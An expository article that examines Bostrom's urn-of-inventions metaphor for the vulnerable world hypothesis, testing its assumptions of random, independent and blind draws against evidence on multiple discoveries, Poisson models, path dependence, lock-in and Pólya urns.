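# Objections to modeling invention as blind draws from an urn of technologies

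## The urn of inventions and the hypothesis it illustrates

The urn model of invention pictures technological progress as humanity repeatedly drawing balls from a large urn without seeing their color beforehand. Each ball stands for a possible idea, discovery or invention, and its color for the effect it will have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the model in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) to introduce the claim that continued invention may at some point give humanity the means of its own ruin, and that the present world order could not be expected to cope. An objection may defeat the model without defeating the claim, or the reverse, so both need to be stated exactly before any objection can be weighed.

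### White, gray and black balls

White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. FBK Magazine's *For a Human-Centered AI* gives oral rehydration solution, which has saved millions of people from diarrheal disease, as an example of a white ball. Its example of a gray ball is nuclear fission, which led to both power stations and the Hiroshima bomb. Bostrom thinks most of the balls drawn so far have been white. He points to a human population about a thousand times larger than it was ten thousand years ago, and to the rise in incomes and life expectancy over the last two centuries.

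A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Bostrom allows that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest could count as a black-ball event for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but the definition excludes this case because those peoples had not invented the technologies. He finds no civilization that its own inventions have destroyed, although he mentions in a note that the people of Easter Island may have contributed to their own collapse by felling their forests. He uses "technology" very broadly to include machines, scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies.

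Bostrom also argues that humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far through luck, not because it has been especially careful or wise about what it invents. "We have just been lucky," he writes. He adds, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," meaning that a ball cannot be returned to the urn once it is drawn.

His main illustration of both is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Suppose instead that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it, and explaining why they should stop looking would have revealed it. A ban on nuclear physics would not have stopped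 the knowledge from leaking, and a ban on glass and batteries would have left plenty of both within reach. Somebody would have destroyed a city out of hatred, greed or curiosity, and others would have followed. Even a collapse of civilization would not have ended the danger, because survivors would remember the method or their descendants would rediscover it when they resumed studying physics.

Nothing known in 1933 ruled out an easy route to nuclear weapons. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy released by a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity, so the first bombs were expensive for other reasons. In Bostrom's terms, humanity drew a gray ball when it invented nuclear weapons, and every new invention is another draw from the urn.

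### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom first states his hypothesis as a claim about the urn, that it contains at least one black ball. He then states it more precisely, without the metaphor. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic ...". This is the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH). It sets no date, and it is conditional on both development continuing and the world staying roughly as it is.

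The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for how the world is roughly organized now. It has three features.

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to rule out illegal acts by individuals and small groups, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. There is no dependable way of solving global coordination problems, above all where states see vital security interests at stake.
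3. Diverse motivations. The world holds a great many actors with a recognizably human spread of motives. Many of them pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The term resembles "anarchy" as scholars of international relations use it, for a world without a government above its states. But Bostrom also counts a degree of anarchy within states, because even a well-run state fails to prevent every murder on its territory.

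Bostrom also defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting longer than a decade. He deliberately sets this threshold well below extinction, and mentions a stricter variant of the hypothesis for readers who care only about existential catastrophe.

He sorts the ways in which a civilization could be vulnerable into four types:

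- Type-0: a technology carries a hidden risk, so that even well-coordinated people who judge it worth using bring about devastation by accident. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into "strange matter".
- Type-1: a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely, as with easy nukes.
- Type-2a: powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do so, as two nuclear rivals would if whoever struck first could escape retaliation.
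- Type-2b: a great many actors each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. Here the example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one.

Bostrom calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) "an open question", but adds that the available evidence would make it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter restatement by Bostrom and van der Merwe for general readers, takes the same position. Nielsen had long taken something like the opposite for granted. His "Friendly World Hypothesis" is that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make its extinction near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He prefers this to a plain denial of the VWH, and treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range with many positions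 in between.

Even if the hypothesis is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because a vulnerable world could escape devastation by leaving the default condition in time. Bostrom considers restricting technological development and changing people's motives, but finds neither very promising as a general remedy. That leaves extremely effective preventive policing, which might amount to continuous surveillance of everybody, and strong global governance. He does not judge whether such measures are desirable overall, but he holds that the VWH gives a reason for them whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. It therefore matters how probable the hypothesis is, and whether the urn helps us estimate that.

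### What the literal urn assumes

Bostrom warns in his first note that the metaphor has "important limitations" and amends it later in the paper. The literal urn is the metaphor without those amendments, and it involves six assumptions.

1. Inventions are separate items. They can be counted, and humanity acquires them singly; in his talk *How civilization could destroy itself*, Bostrom describes people pulling out "one ball after another".
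2. Draws are random. Chance settles which ball comes out, and every ball in the urn is as likely as every other.
3. Draws are independent. The odds on the next ball do not depend on which balls came before.
4. Color is unseen before the draw. Nobody can tell a black ball from a white one while it is still in the urn.
5. Color belongs to the ball alone, and a ball is either black or not. A technology has the same color whoever draws it, in whatever order and under whatever institutions.
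6. No ball can go back.

Bostrom commits to these to different degrees. He asserts the sixth outright and acknowledges the fourth as a property of the original model, in which each color "comes as a complete surprise". His definition of a black ball fits the fifth only loosely, because what a technology does "by default" depends on the default condition of the world. The 2021 restatement, however, drops those words and describes a technology that invariably destroys its inventors. He doesn't state randomness or independence. The urn suggests both because it is a standard device for teaching probability, and anyone who wants to calculate with the model has to assume them.

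The terms "blind", "random" and "independent" are easy to confuse. A pack of 52 cards, in which the ace of spades is the fatal card, helps to distinguish them.

If a dealer arranges a pack in an order he knows and a player takes cards from the top, face down, the player draws blind but not at random. The ace's position is already fixed, and a player who knew the dealer's habits might guess it. If the dealer instead shuffles thoroughly and the player keeps each card, the draws are blind and random but not independent. The chance of drawing the ace is 1 in 52 on the first card and 1 in 51 on the second if the first was not the ace, and the last card is certain to be the ace if none of the others were. To make the draws independent, with a chance of 1 in 52 every time, the player must return each card and the dealer must reshuffle. A shuffled pack with marked backs is in random order, but a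 player who can read the marks does not draw blind and can refuse the ace. Evidence that invention is not random would therefore leave open whether it is blind, and vice versa.

### The simplest calculation

With all six assumptions in place, the urn yields numbers. Bostrom himself supplies none, but Engler and Fischer (2024), in *Drawing blanks and winning*, take his urn as the starting point for an attempt to quantify the catastrophic risk that comes with human ingenuity. The most basic version of such a calculation needs only two quantities, the share p of balls that are black and the number n of draws. The chance that a single draw misses black is 1 − p. The chance that n draws all miss it is that figure multiplied by itself n times:

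chance of survival = (1 − p)^n

If one ball in a thousand is black, p is 0.1 per cent, and civilization has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 draws and about a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 5,000. The chance of survival falls below 50 per cent at the 693rd draw. For small p the formula is very close to e^(−pn), so the risk depends almost entirely on the product of p and n. If black balls were ten times rarer, civilization could draw ten times as many balls at about the same risk. With p at 0.01 per cent, the chance of surviving 5,000 draws is about 61 per cent. But as long as p stays fixed above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero as n grows. This agrees with Bostrom's statement that if there is a black ball in the urn and research continues, humanity will eventually pull it out.

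Each part of the formula depends on particular assumptions. The number n requires separate items to count. The number p requires that color belong to the ball and that every ball be either black or not, since otherwise the urn would have no fixed share of black balls. Treating that share as the chance of disaster on any one draw requires the draws to be random, and also blind, because inventors who could recognize a black ball might leave it in the urn. Multiplying the same factor n times requires the draws to be independent. A single black ball outweighs any number of white ones because nobody can put it back, and because the calculation assumes that civilization stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. The formula has no term for the "unless" clause of the VWH.

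Draws are not strictly independent if balls are never returned to the urn. If an urn holds 1,000 balls and one is black, p is 0.1 per cent, and the formula gives a civilization a 37 per cent chance of avoiding the black ball over 1,000 draws. But without returning any balls, the civilization would empty the urn and be certain to draw it. With a million balls, 1,000 of them black, the chance of surviving 1,000 draws is about 37 per cent whether or not balls are returned. The formula is therefore an approximation for an urn that holds far more balls than anyone will draw, which is consistent with Bostrom's description of his urn as "giant".

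Economists had made a similar calculation before Bostrom's paper appeared. Jones (2010), in *Life and Growth*, describes a "Russian roulette" theory of economic growth, in which nearly all new ideas raise consumption but each carries a tiny chance of massive loss of life. In his simplest model, people choose a growth rate g, and their chance of surviving into the next period is e^(−δg), where δ measures how deadly growth is. The risk can be read as falling on individuals separately or on the whole economy at once. In one numerical example, δ is one tenth and consumption grows fivefold each generation. If the risk falls on the whole economy, it then has a 67 per cent chance of surviving each generation. Its chance of surviving many generations shrinks just as (1 − p)^n does, and Jones concludes that such an economy will, with probability one, grow until disaster ends it.

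If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as the people he models get richer, they come to value extra years of life more than extra goods. They then choose slower and slower growth, and in the simple model they eventually stop growing altogether. An economy that has survived until then survives forever. The survival formula does not include this choice, because n is given from outside.

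The urn model also doesn't specify when draws happen. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* observes that in Bostrom's analogy, faster growth means pulling the balls out faster, with no effect on the probability of a black one. If each draw has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a black ball, a thousand draws carry a 63 per cent risk of ruin whether they take a decade or a century.

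## What simultaneous discovery shows about chance in invention

Two or more people often make the same discovery without learning of it from one another. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed the calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at evolution by natural selection. (Roughly) Daily (2025) adds the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented separately in the 1930s. Sociologists of science call such cases multiple discoveries, or "multiples", and call a discovery that only one person or team makes a "singleton". Multiples seem to tell against the assumption that chance settles which ball comes out of the urn. The argument has three steps:

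1. Multiple discoveries are common.
2. Random draws from a vast urn would almost never coincide.
3. Invention is therefore not a random draw from a vast urn.

Judging this requires numbers for both "common" and "vast". The urn model also needs a small change, because a ball can't be drawn twice, so on a strict reading multiples could not happen at all. Suppose instead that many inventors reach in at about the same time without seeing one another's choices (Bostrom himself speaks of many hands in the urn), so that two of them can pick the same ball.

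### How often random draws would coincide

If inventors make 1,000 draws from an urn of 10 million possible inventions, and each draw is equally likely to land on any of them, the draws form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Each pair has a 1 in 10 million chance of matching. The expected number of matches is therefore 499,500 / 10,000,000, or about 0.05, which means an average of one multiple discovery for every twenty runs of 1,000 draws.

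This result depends on how the number of draws compares with the size of the urn, so it isn't decisive. With the same 10 million balls and about 54,000 draws, the expected number of coincidences rises to almost 150. It is also almost 150 with 1,000 draws from an urn of about 3,400 balls. A historian who has found 150 multiples therefore can't rule out chance from that count alone. The historian also needs to know what share of all discoveries are multiples, which would be less than 0.3 per cent for the larger urn.

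### The lists of multiples

The best-known evidence is lists of "multiples", which are discoveries or inventions made independently by more than one person. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published 148 cases and remarked, as Heleo quotes them, that further research could extend the list considerably. The sociologist Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that the history of science records thousands of such cases. His own study of multiples, published in 1961, used a collection that Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, put at 264 cases from 1600 to 1950. Merton also noticed that the idea of multiple discovery was itself a multiple, since writers as different as Macaulay, Engels and Einstein had repeatedly pointed it out.

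Merton thought that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. He also proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that singletons are the cases that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples, the chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many discoveries that others later made. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". It is hard to refute because a defender can always treat a singleton as a multiple that the first announcement cut short.

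Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that the compilers of these lists looked for multiples instead of surveying discoveries in general, so they showed that independent discovery is possible but not how often it happens.

It is also unclear what belongs on a list of simultaneous discoveries. Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and Alexander Lodygin each have a claim to the light bulb, but they made different lamps, so they count as inventors of the same thing only under a broad description. The narrower the description, the more balls the urn contains and the fewer coincidences it yields. An INSEAD Knowledge article on such "idea twins" mentions decades of sometimes fierce debate over when two ideas count as the same, since two people can reach the same idea by different routes and put it in different words.

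Independence is just as hard to establish. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) traces how researchers in many fields arrived at similar mathematics for systems close to a tipping point. Between six and twelve of these fields count as cases of convergent discovery, depending on how strictly one defines independence. The neuroscientists John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz, for example, are only a qualified case because they cited the physicist Per Bak.

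### How often researchers collide

Several researchers have tried to find the share that the lists leave out, and Clancy's review collects their results. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966. Of these, 63 per cent said that someone had anticipated their work at least once in their careers. This is weaker support for Merton than it sounds, because a career includes many projects. Only 1.2 per cent said that someone had already anticipated their current project. Clancy estimates that the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent, assuming the average project was half finished.

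Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had much better data, from structural biology between 1999 and 2017. Biologists who work out the shape of a protein normally submit their model to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams were working on the same or a closely related protein without relying on anybody's memory. They found multiple discovery for 2.9 per cent of proteins. Deryc Painter and colleagues looked for new technical terms in papers on evolutionary medicine, and found that 197 of 3,488 terms, or 5.6 per cent, first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this figure is too high, because the same author may have written several of the papers that introduced a term.

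Patent data give lower figures. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent, and when two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened an "interference" to decide between them. It decided 1,329 interferences between 1998 and 2014. Clancy calculates that even if every one was a true multiple, they affected only about 0.02 per cent of the 6.3 million successful applications from a comparable period. But interferences cover only near-simultaneous claims. In a sample of 1.4 million patents, examiners later cited about 14 per cent as grounds for rejecting somebody else's application as not new. Clancy lowers this to at most 8 per cent over a decade after allowing for partial overlaps. He puts little weight even on that figure, because some of the later applicants may have known about the earlier patent and tried to patent a variation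 of it.

Computer searches of the scientific literature can find many more simultaneous discoveries than a historian could, but they don't show what share of all discoveries are simultaneous. Michaël Bikard identified 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers that other scientists habitually cite together, as if for a single idea. His method works only for papers with enough citations of the right kind, so nobody can calculate that share from his total.

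Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, trained a model on the citations among some 330,000 physics papers and picked out pairs from the same year that later researchers had used in the most similar way. They then checked 80 papers with more than 300 citations each. Of these, 64 belonged to simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 cases the matching papers came from the same authors, who had spread one finding over several papers. The remaining 34 cases, less than half of the papers checked, were independent. In one of the clearest, teams under Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle, now called the J/psi meson, on November 11, 1974.

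These figures count against the claim that multiples are common, at least among ordinary discoveries, since only two or three papers in a hundred are involved. But that rate is still hundreds of times higher than the 0.005 per cent that 1,000 uniform draws from 10 million possibilities would produce. The objection therefore still holds if its first step is weakened to say that multiples are much more common than uniform draws would make them.

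Multiples also cluster around important work. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received an average of 26 citations in the next five years, against 17 for the others. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Hill and Stein could predict much of this interest from facts available before anybody began work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. This is better evidence against uniform draws than the coincidences themselves, because it shows why the odds are unequal. Researchers can often see which problems are worth solving, and many choose the same ones. They may still be blind in Bostrom's sense, because they can know that a protein matters without knowing what harm somebody could do with its structure.

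### How chance can produce many multiples

The historian of science Derek Price suggested a way in which chance could account for multiples after all. In his model many people attempt each discovery, and whether any of them succeeds is a matter of luck. Suppose that each possible discovery receives m successful attempts on average during some period, that all discoveries have the same average, and that one success makes another neither more nor less likely. The number of successes then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent chance events:

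share of possible discoveries with exactly k successes = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With m equal to 1, about 37 per cent of possible discoveries are never made, another 37 per cent are made exactly once, and the remaining 26 per cent are made two or more times. Historians can count only the 63 per cent that somebody made, and 42 per cent of those (26 out of 63) are multiples. A historian who found so many multiples might well conclude that discoveries were bound to happen, although people had missed more than a third of the possible ones.

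| Average successes per possible discovery (m) | Possible discoveries that nobody makes | Multiples among the discoveries made |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 97% |

Multiples therefore suggest that discoveries are inevitable only when nearly all discoveries are multiples. If the equal-odds model held for structural biology, Hill and Stein's figure of 2.9 per cent would imply an m of about 0.06, and more than nine in ten of the possible discoveries would not be made in the period.

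The case where m equals 1 also describes an urn. A thousand uniform random draws from 1,000 balls, with each ball put back after it is drawn, leave about 37 per cent of the balls undrawn. Abundant multiples therefore refute uniform chance only for an urn that is vast compared with the number of people drawing from it. A defender of randomness could reply that only a small part of Bostrom's "giant" urn is within reach at any time.

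The psychologist Simonton describes two tests of the chance explanation in *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own publications. In 1978 he found that the Poisson distribution could predict almost all the variation in how many discoveries had two discoverers, three, four and so on, in data compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He inferred that a large proportion of possible discoveries end in total failure and that progress in science and technology is largely indeterminate. In 1979 he used 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors to compare chance with two older explanations, individual genius and the "zeitgeist", or the intellectual climate of the time. Chance performed best, followed by the zeitgeist.

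Kelly (2010), a writer on technology, also cites Simonton but draws nearly the opposite lesson. He suggests that if history started again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order, a form of technological determinism. He argues that if inventions were inevitable, we would expect inventors to be interchangeable, and he takes Simonton to have found this. But we would also expect inventors to be interchangeable if success were mostly luck, and in that case an invention might have been made by someone else or not made at that time.

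Merton believed that discoveries are inevitable, but he saw part of this problem. He wrote that inevitability holds only under "still poorly identified" conditions, because we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He warned that if fewer people work on the problem, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

### Where the Poisson model fails

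If m is 1, then 264 multiples, the number in Merton's collection, should include about 184 discoveries with two discoverers, 61 with three, 15 with four, 3 with five and fewer than one with six or more. Li and colleagues compared curves of this kind with Merton's cases, with 1,434 multiples they attribute to Simonton, with 880 from the Protein Data Bank and with 624 they identified themselves. In all four sets, they found more discoveries with many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts.

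This does not make Simonton's result wrong. Doubles and triples account for over 90% of the multiples the model predicts, so a curve that fits them will capture most of the variation even if it does not fit the rare multiples with six or seven discoverers.

The model also assumes that discoverers do not affect one another, which can't be quite true, because scientists generally stop working on a problem when they read that it has been solved. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner examined this in *Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1983), subtitled "A test of the communication theory" in the IsisCB bibliography. Communication can hide multiples, since the scientists who gave up never appear in the counts. Simonton likewise thought that the recorded number of multiples might be a great underestimate, especially for those with few discoverers. But communication that stops others would shorten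 the tail of the distribution, so it can't explain the long tail that Li and colleagues found.

Unequal popularity can produce many multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. Suppose that 1,000 discoveries are possible. Of these, 900 are obscure and receive an average of 0.1 successful attempts each, while the other 100 are prominent and receive an average of 5. About 185 discoveries will be made. Slightly more than half of these will be multiples, and some will have eight or nine discoverers. Luck still decides who succeeds and when, but people will find about 99 of the 100 prominent discoveries and only about 86 of the 900 obscure ones.

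Li and colleagues reject the Poisson model but still draw the stronger conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Their evidence is not enough to show this, because it comes entirely from breakthroughs that somebody made and cannot include any that were missed, which left no papers to count.

Their own set of multiples also depends on an unreliable measure. They counted papers as versions of one discovery if each had displaced the same earlier paper in later citations, and they measured displacement with the "disruption index", which is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the works it built on. Kim and colleagues showed that this index is badly inaccurate for simultaneous discoveries in particular. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on why particles have mass cited the independent paper by François Englert and Robert Brout, and that one citation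 moved it from the top 1.3 per cent of papers on the index to the bottom 0.1 per cent.

The resulting category can include discoveries that were not fully independent, such as those in the 1953 papers on the structure of DNA. Li and colleagues treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as having proposed the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson had seen one of Franklin and Gosling's X-ray photographs before he and Crick completed their model, so that model was not independent of Franklin and Gosling's work.

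### What a researcher's restraint can achieve

In the "easy nukes" story, Leo Szilard could not have protected the world by keeping silent, because other physicists would soon have found the same thing. Whether the same is true of a real discovery depends on how likely others are to make it. Clancy starts from a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that somebody else will publish a given idea. If the first discoverer drops the idea and this chance stays constant, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years. For an important idea, he supposes a 10 per cent chance each year, which reduces the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years to 12 per cent and makes the average delay ten years.

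The constant chance of rediscovery is a guess, as Clancy acknowledges. Rediscovery may become easier as knowledge around the gap fills in, or harder as researchers move on. Long breaks in scientific contact provide a partial test. During the First World War, citations to papers from the opposing side fell by 85 per cent relative to their earlier share, and the topics on which the two sides published drifted further apart each year. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Isolated communities evidently do not make all the same discoveries at the same time. Clancy suspects that they may still converge on the most important ones, but the evidence he reviews does not settle the question.

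The Poisson model can be used to compare the effect of one team's restraint with that of many. Suppose that fifty equally capable teams are pursuing a dangerous discovery and that together they would average five successes in a decade. The chance that nobody succeeds is 0.7 per cent. If one team gives up for ethical reasons, the average falls to 4.9 and the chance that nobody succeeds is still 0.7 per cent. If forty teams give up, the average falls to 1 and the chance rises to 37 per cent. Merton made a related point about funding when he warned that governments which cut "wasteful duplication" might lose the discovery as well. By the same reasoning, a government that wanted to delay a discovery could cut duplication on purpose.

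This also changes the simplest calculation of survival, in which every draw has the same chance p of being black. In the example with prominent and obscure discoveries, a black ball among the prominent 100 has a 99 per cent chance of being drawn during the period, while one among the obscure 900 has a chance of less than 10 per cent, even though the share of black balls in the urn is the same in both cases. Extra researchers working on the same problem add few new balls to those drawn, but they make it much more likely that somebody will draw the one they are all seeking.

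The random urn model fails because some technologies are more likely to be discovered than others, but this does little to weaken Bostrom's case. If many people are already searching an area because it promises profit, prestige or military advantage, a dangerous technology there is more likely to be discovered than it would be under uniform chance, and a single researcher who withholds it will probably only delay it. In an obscure field where nobody else expects to find anything important, one person could keep a discovery secret for decades, provided that they recognize the danger before publishing.

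## How earlier inventions shape later ones

Bostrom amends his urn metaphor so that draws are no longer independent. He imagines strings or elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along. He also supposes that the urn is "highly tubular", because people have to invent certain technologies before they can reach others. He remarks that we are unlikely to find a society that uses both jet planes and flint axes. But he does not work out how the strings would change the chance of drawing a black ball. They could raise or lower it, depending on how one invention affects the next.

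### Prerequisites, reinforcement and lock-in

Some inventions need earlier ones. In Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, Étienne Fortier-Dubois gives the example of weather forecasts, which were impossible before the telegraph because messages traveled too slowly to keep ahead of the weather. A prerequisite makes a later invention possible but does not bring it about. Hourglasses need blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East were making about 2,000 years ago, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338.

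An invention can also encourage later ones by attracting people to a field, which is called reinforcement. After the first hot-air balloons flew near Paris in 1783, a "balloon craze" followed, and within months aeronauts were trying gases lighter than air. Their success led Jean-Pierre Minckelers in Leuven to investigate flammable gases, and by 1785 he had made gas from coal and built a prototype gas light. Gas lighting did not need balloons as forecasting needed the telegraph, but without them Minckelers might have worked on something else. *From centrality to productivity* (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that firms also usually start from what they have already done, which confines their search to neighboring technologies.

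In lock-in, an early lead shuts out the alternatives. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, illustrates it with the standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. George Stephenson had used that width on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for the first modern railways. Engineers have usually favored a broader gauge, but more than half of the world's railway routes now have Stephenson's. Although none of his equipment is still running, the gauge survives because new wheels and track must fit those already in use, and because a railway gains by matching its neighbors. *Anchored Exploration in Product Evolution* (2026) reports a related pattern in semiconductors, where a set of interface features can persist while clock ratings and packages change.

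All three are forms of path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on the order and accidents of earlier ones. Prerequisites are the easiest to map. Fortier-Dubois's chart of the history of technology held over 1,550 technologies and 1,700 connections when he described it, and *Historical Tech Tree* (Downes, 2025) counts 1,919 technologies and 2,239 connections. Fortier-Dubois compiled the chart by hand, mostly from Wikipedia, and included inspirations as well as strict requirements. One connection runs from the Colt revolver to an astronomer's rotating camera and eventually to the movie camera.

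In *The Scientific Contribution Graph*, Jansen (2026) built a much larger dataset by using a language model to extract 6 million contributions from 655,000 scientific papers and link them by 36 million prerequisites, about six per contribution. The historical chart has little more than one connection per technology, so the number of dependencies per invention varies greatly with how finely the compiler divides inventions and what counts as a link. Jansen's prerequisites are things that researchers describe building on in their papers but might have managed without. He also tested whether language models could identify the existing work that a new technology would require. The best scored 0.48, where a perfect ranking scores 1, and models had performed near chance two years earlier. Neither dataset includes technologies that nobody developed, so neither can show how many of the urn's technologies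 became unreachable because of earlier choices.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how chance can produce lock-in when a technology improves as more people adopt it. Puffert gives a numerical version with two techniques, A and B. Half of the adopters initially value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Every ten adoptions of a technique add 1 to its value for everybody. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks the technique worth more to them at that moment.

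At first people follow their own preferences, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each adoption, like a running count of heads against tails. But once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, it is worth more even to people who would have preferred B, so everyone after that chooses A. The same applies to B if it gets that far ahead. One technique is certain to reach a lead of 21 eventually, after about 440 adoptions on average, but nobody can predict which.

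Arthur (1983) described four features of such contests between technologies in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. The worse technology may win, small taxes or subsidies may fail to dislodge the winner, full knowledge of supply and demand is not enough to predict the winner, and small accidents at the start do not average out. One of his examples was the automobile of the 1890s, for which steam, electric and gasoline engines competed. He did not think that every technology behaves this way. Hydroelectric power becomes costlier as the good dam sites fill up, and technologies with such diminishing returns tend to share the market in predictable proportions.

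Whether lock-in produces bad outcomes is more controversial. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 at the start and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B is worth only 4 but gains 3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone else, because B doesn't improve unless people adopt it. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that somebody who could foresee this would have a reason to prevent it. For example, the owner of B could sell it below cost to the first customers and recover the loss later. Puffert replies that people can seldom foresee that much about new technologies, and that lock-in may occur before anybody knows what the alternatives would have been worth.

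Dangerous technologies raise a further difficulty because the payoffs in these examples go only to adopters. If a technique is better because it is less likely to kill bystanders, its owner may have no way to charge them for their safety. The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe is therefore weakest for technologies that endanger the most bystanders.

The best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, is a poor one to rely on. IIASA, the research institute that published Arthur's working paper, gives the popular account, in which an inefficient keyboard dominates the market because of increasing returns. This account comes from the economist Paul David, who argued that QWERTY won because typing schools happened to teach touch typing on it first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could hire typists who knew them, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices used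 it. David also cited experiments in which the Dvorak keyboard, a rival layout from the 1930s, performed much better.

Liebowitz and Margolis showed that those experiments were dubious. They cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, and concluded that retraining typists could never pay for itself. This greatly weakens the claim that the world is stuck with a bad keyboard, but does much less to weaken the claim that the keyboard was adopted because of accidents. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis did not address David's account of the typing schools. They argued that manufacturers of other keyboards could have offered training with their machines, but gave no evidence that any did at the time. An early accident can determine which technology wins even if the loser was no better. The railway gauge is stronger evidence of lock-in, since the engineers'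 preference for broader track is on record.

### Urns in which draws depend on one another

Independence is an assumption of the literal urn, not of urns in general. In an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya, each drawn ball goes back together with another of the same color. Suppose it starts with one red ball and one blue. The chance of drawing red is 1/2. If red comes up, the urn holds two reds and a blue, so the chance of a second red is 2/3, and after that the chance of a third is 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore

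1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

With independent draws at even odds it would be 1/8.

Over many draws the share of red balls settles down, but to a different value in each run. All values between 0 and 100 per cent are equally likely, so in about one run in five a single color ends up with more than 90 per cent of the balls. A person who saw only one such run might conclude that the winning color was bound to win. Kelly suggests that a second run of history would yield much the same inventions. That would be false of this urn, and we have only one history to judge from.

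Reinforcement changes the chance of survival as well. If a Pólya urn starts with one black ball and 999 white ones, the chance of avoiding black on n draws is 999/1000 × 1000/1001 × 1001/1002 and so on, which simplifies to

chance of survival = 999 / (999 + n)

Suppose the odds of drawing a black ball start at one in a thousand, and each white ball drawn adds another white ball to the urn. The chance of drawing no black ball is then 50 per cent over 1,000 draws and 17 per cent over 5,000. If the odds stay fixed at one in a thousand, the figures are 37 per cent and 0.7 per cent. Adding white balls makes each successive draw slightly safer, so the chance of avoiding a black ball still approaches zero in the long run, but much more slowly.

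This calculation should not give us much comfort. Success with harmless technologies leads people to a field, and a field that has yielded many white balls may still contain a black one. The calculation instead assumes that such success leads people to more harmless technologies.

Pólya's urn also can't produce anything new, since it only ever contains the colors it started with. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) removed this limitation in *The dynamics of correlated novelties* with an "urn model with triggering". They wanted to capture the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", the set of things one step away from what already exists. Each new thing brings others within one step, so the set expands as people explore it.

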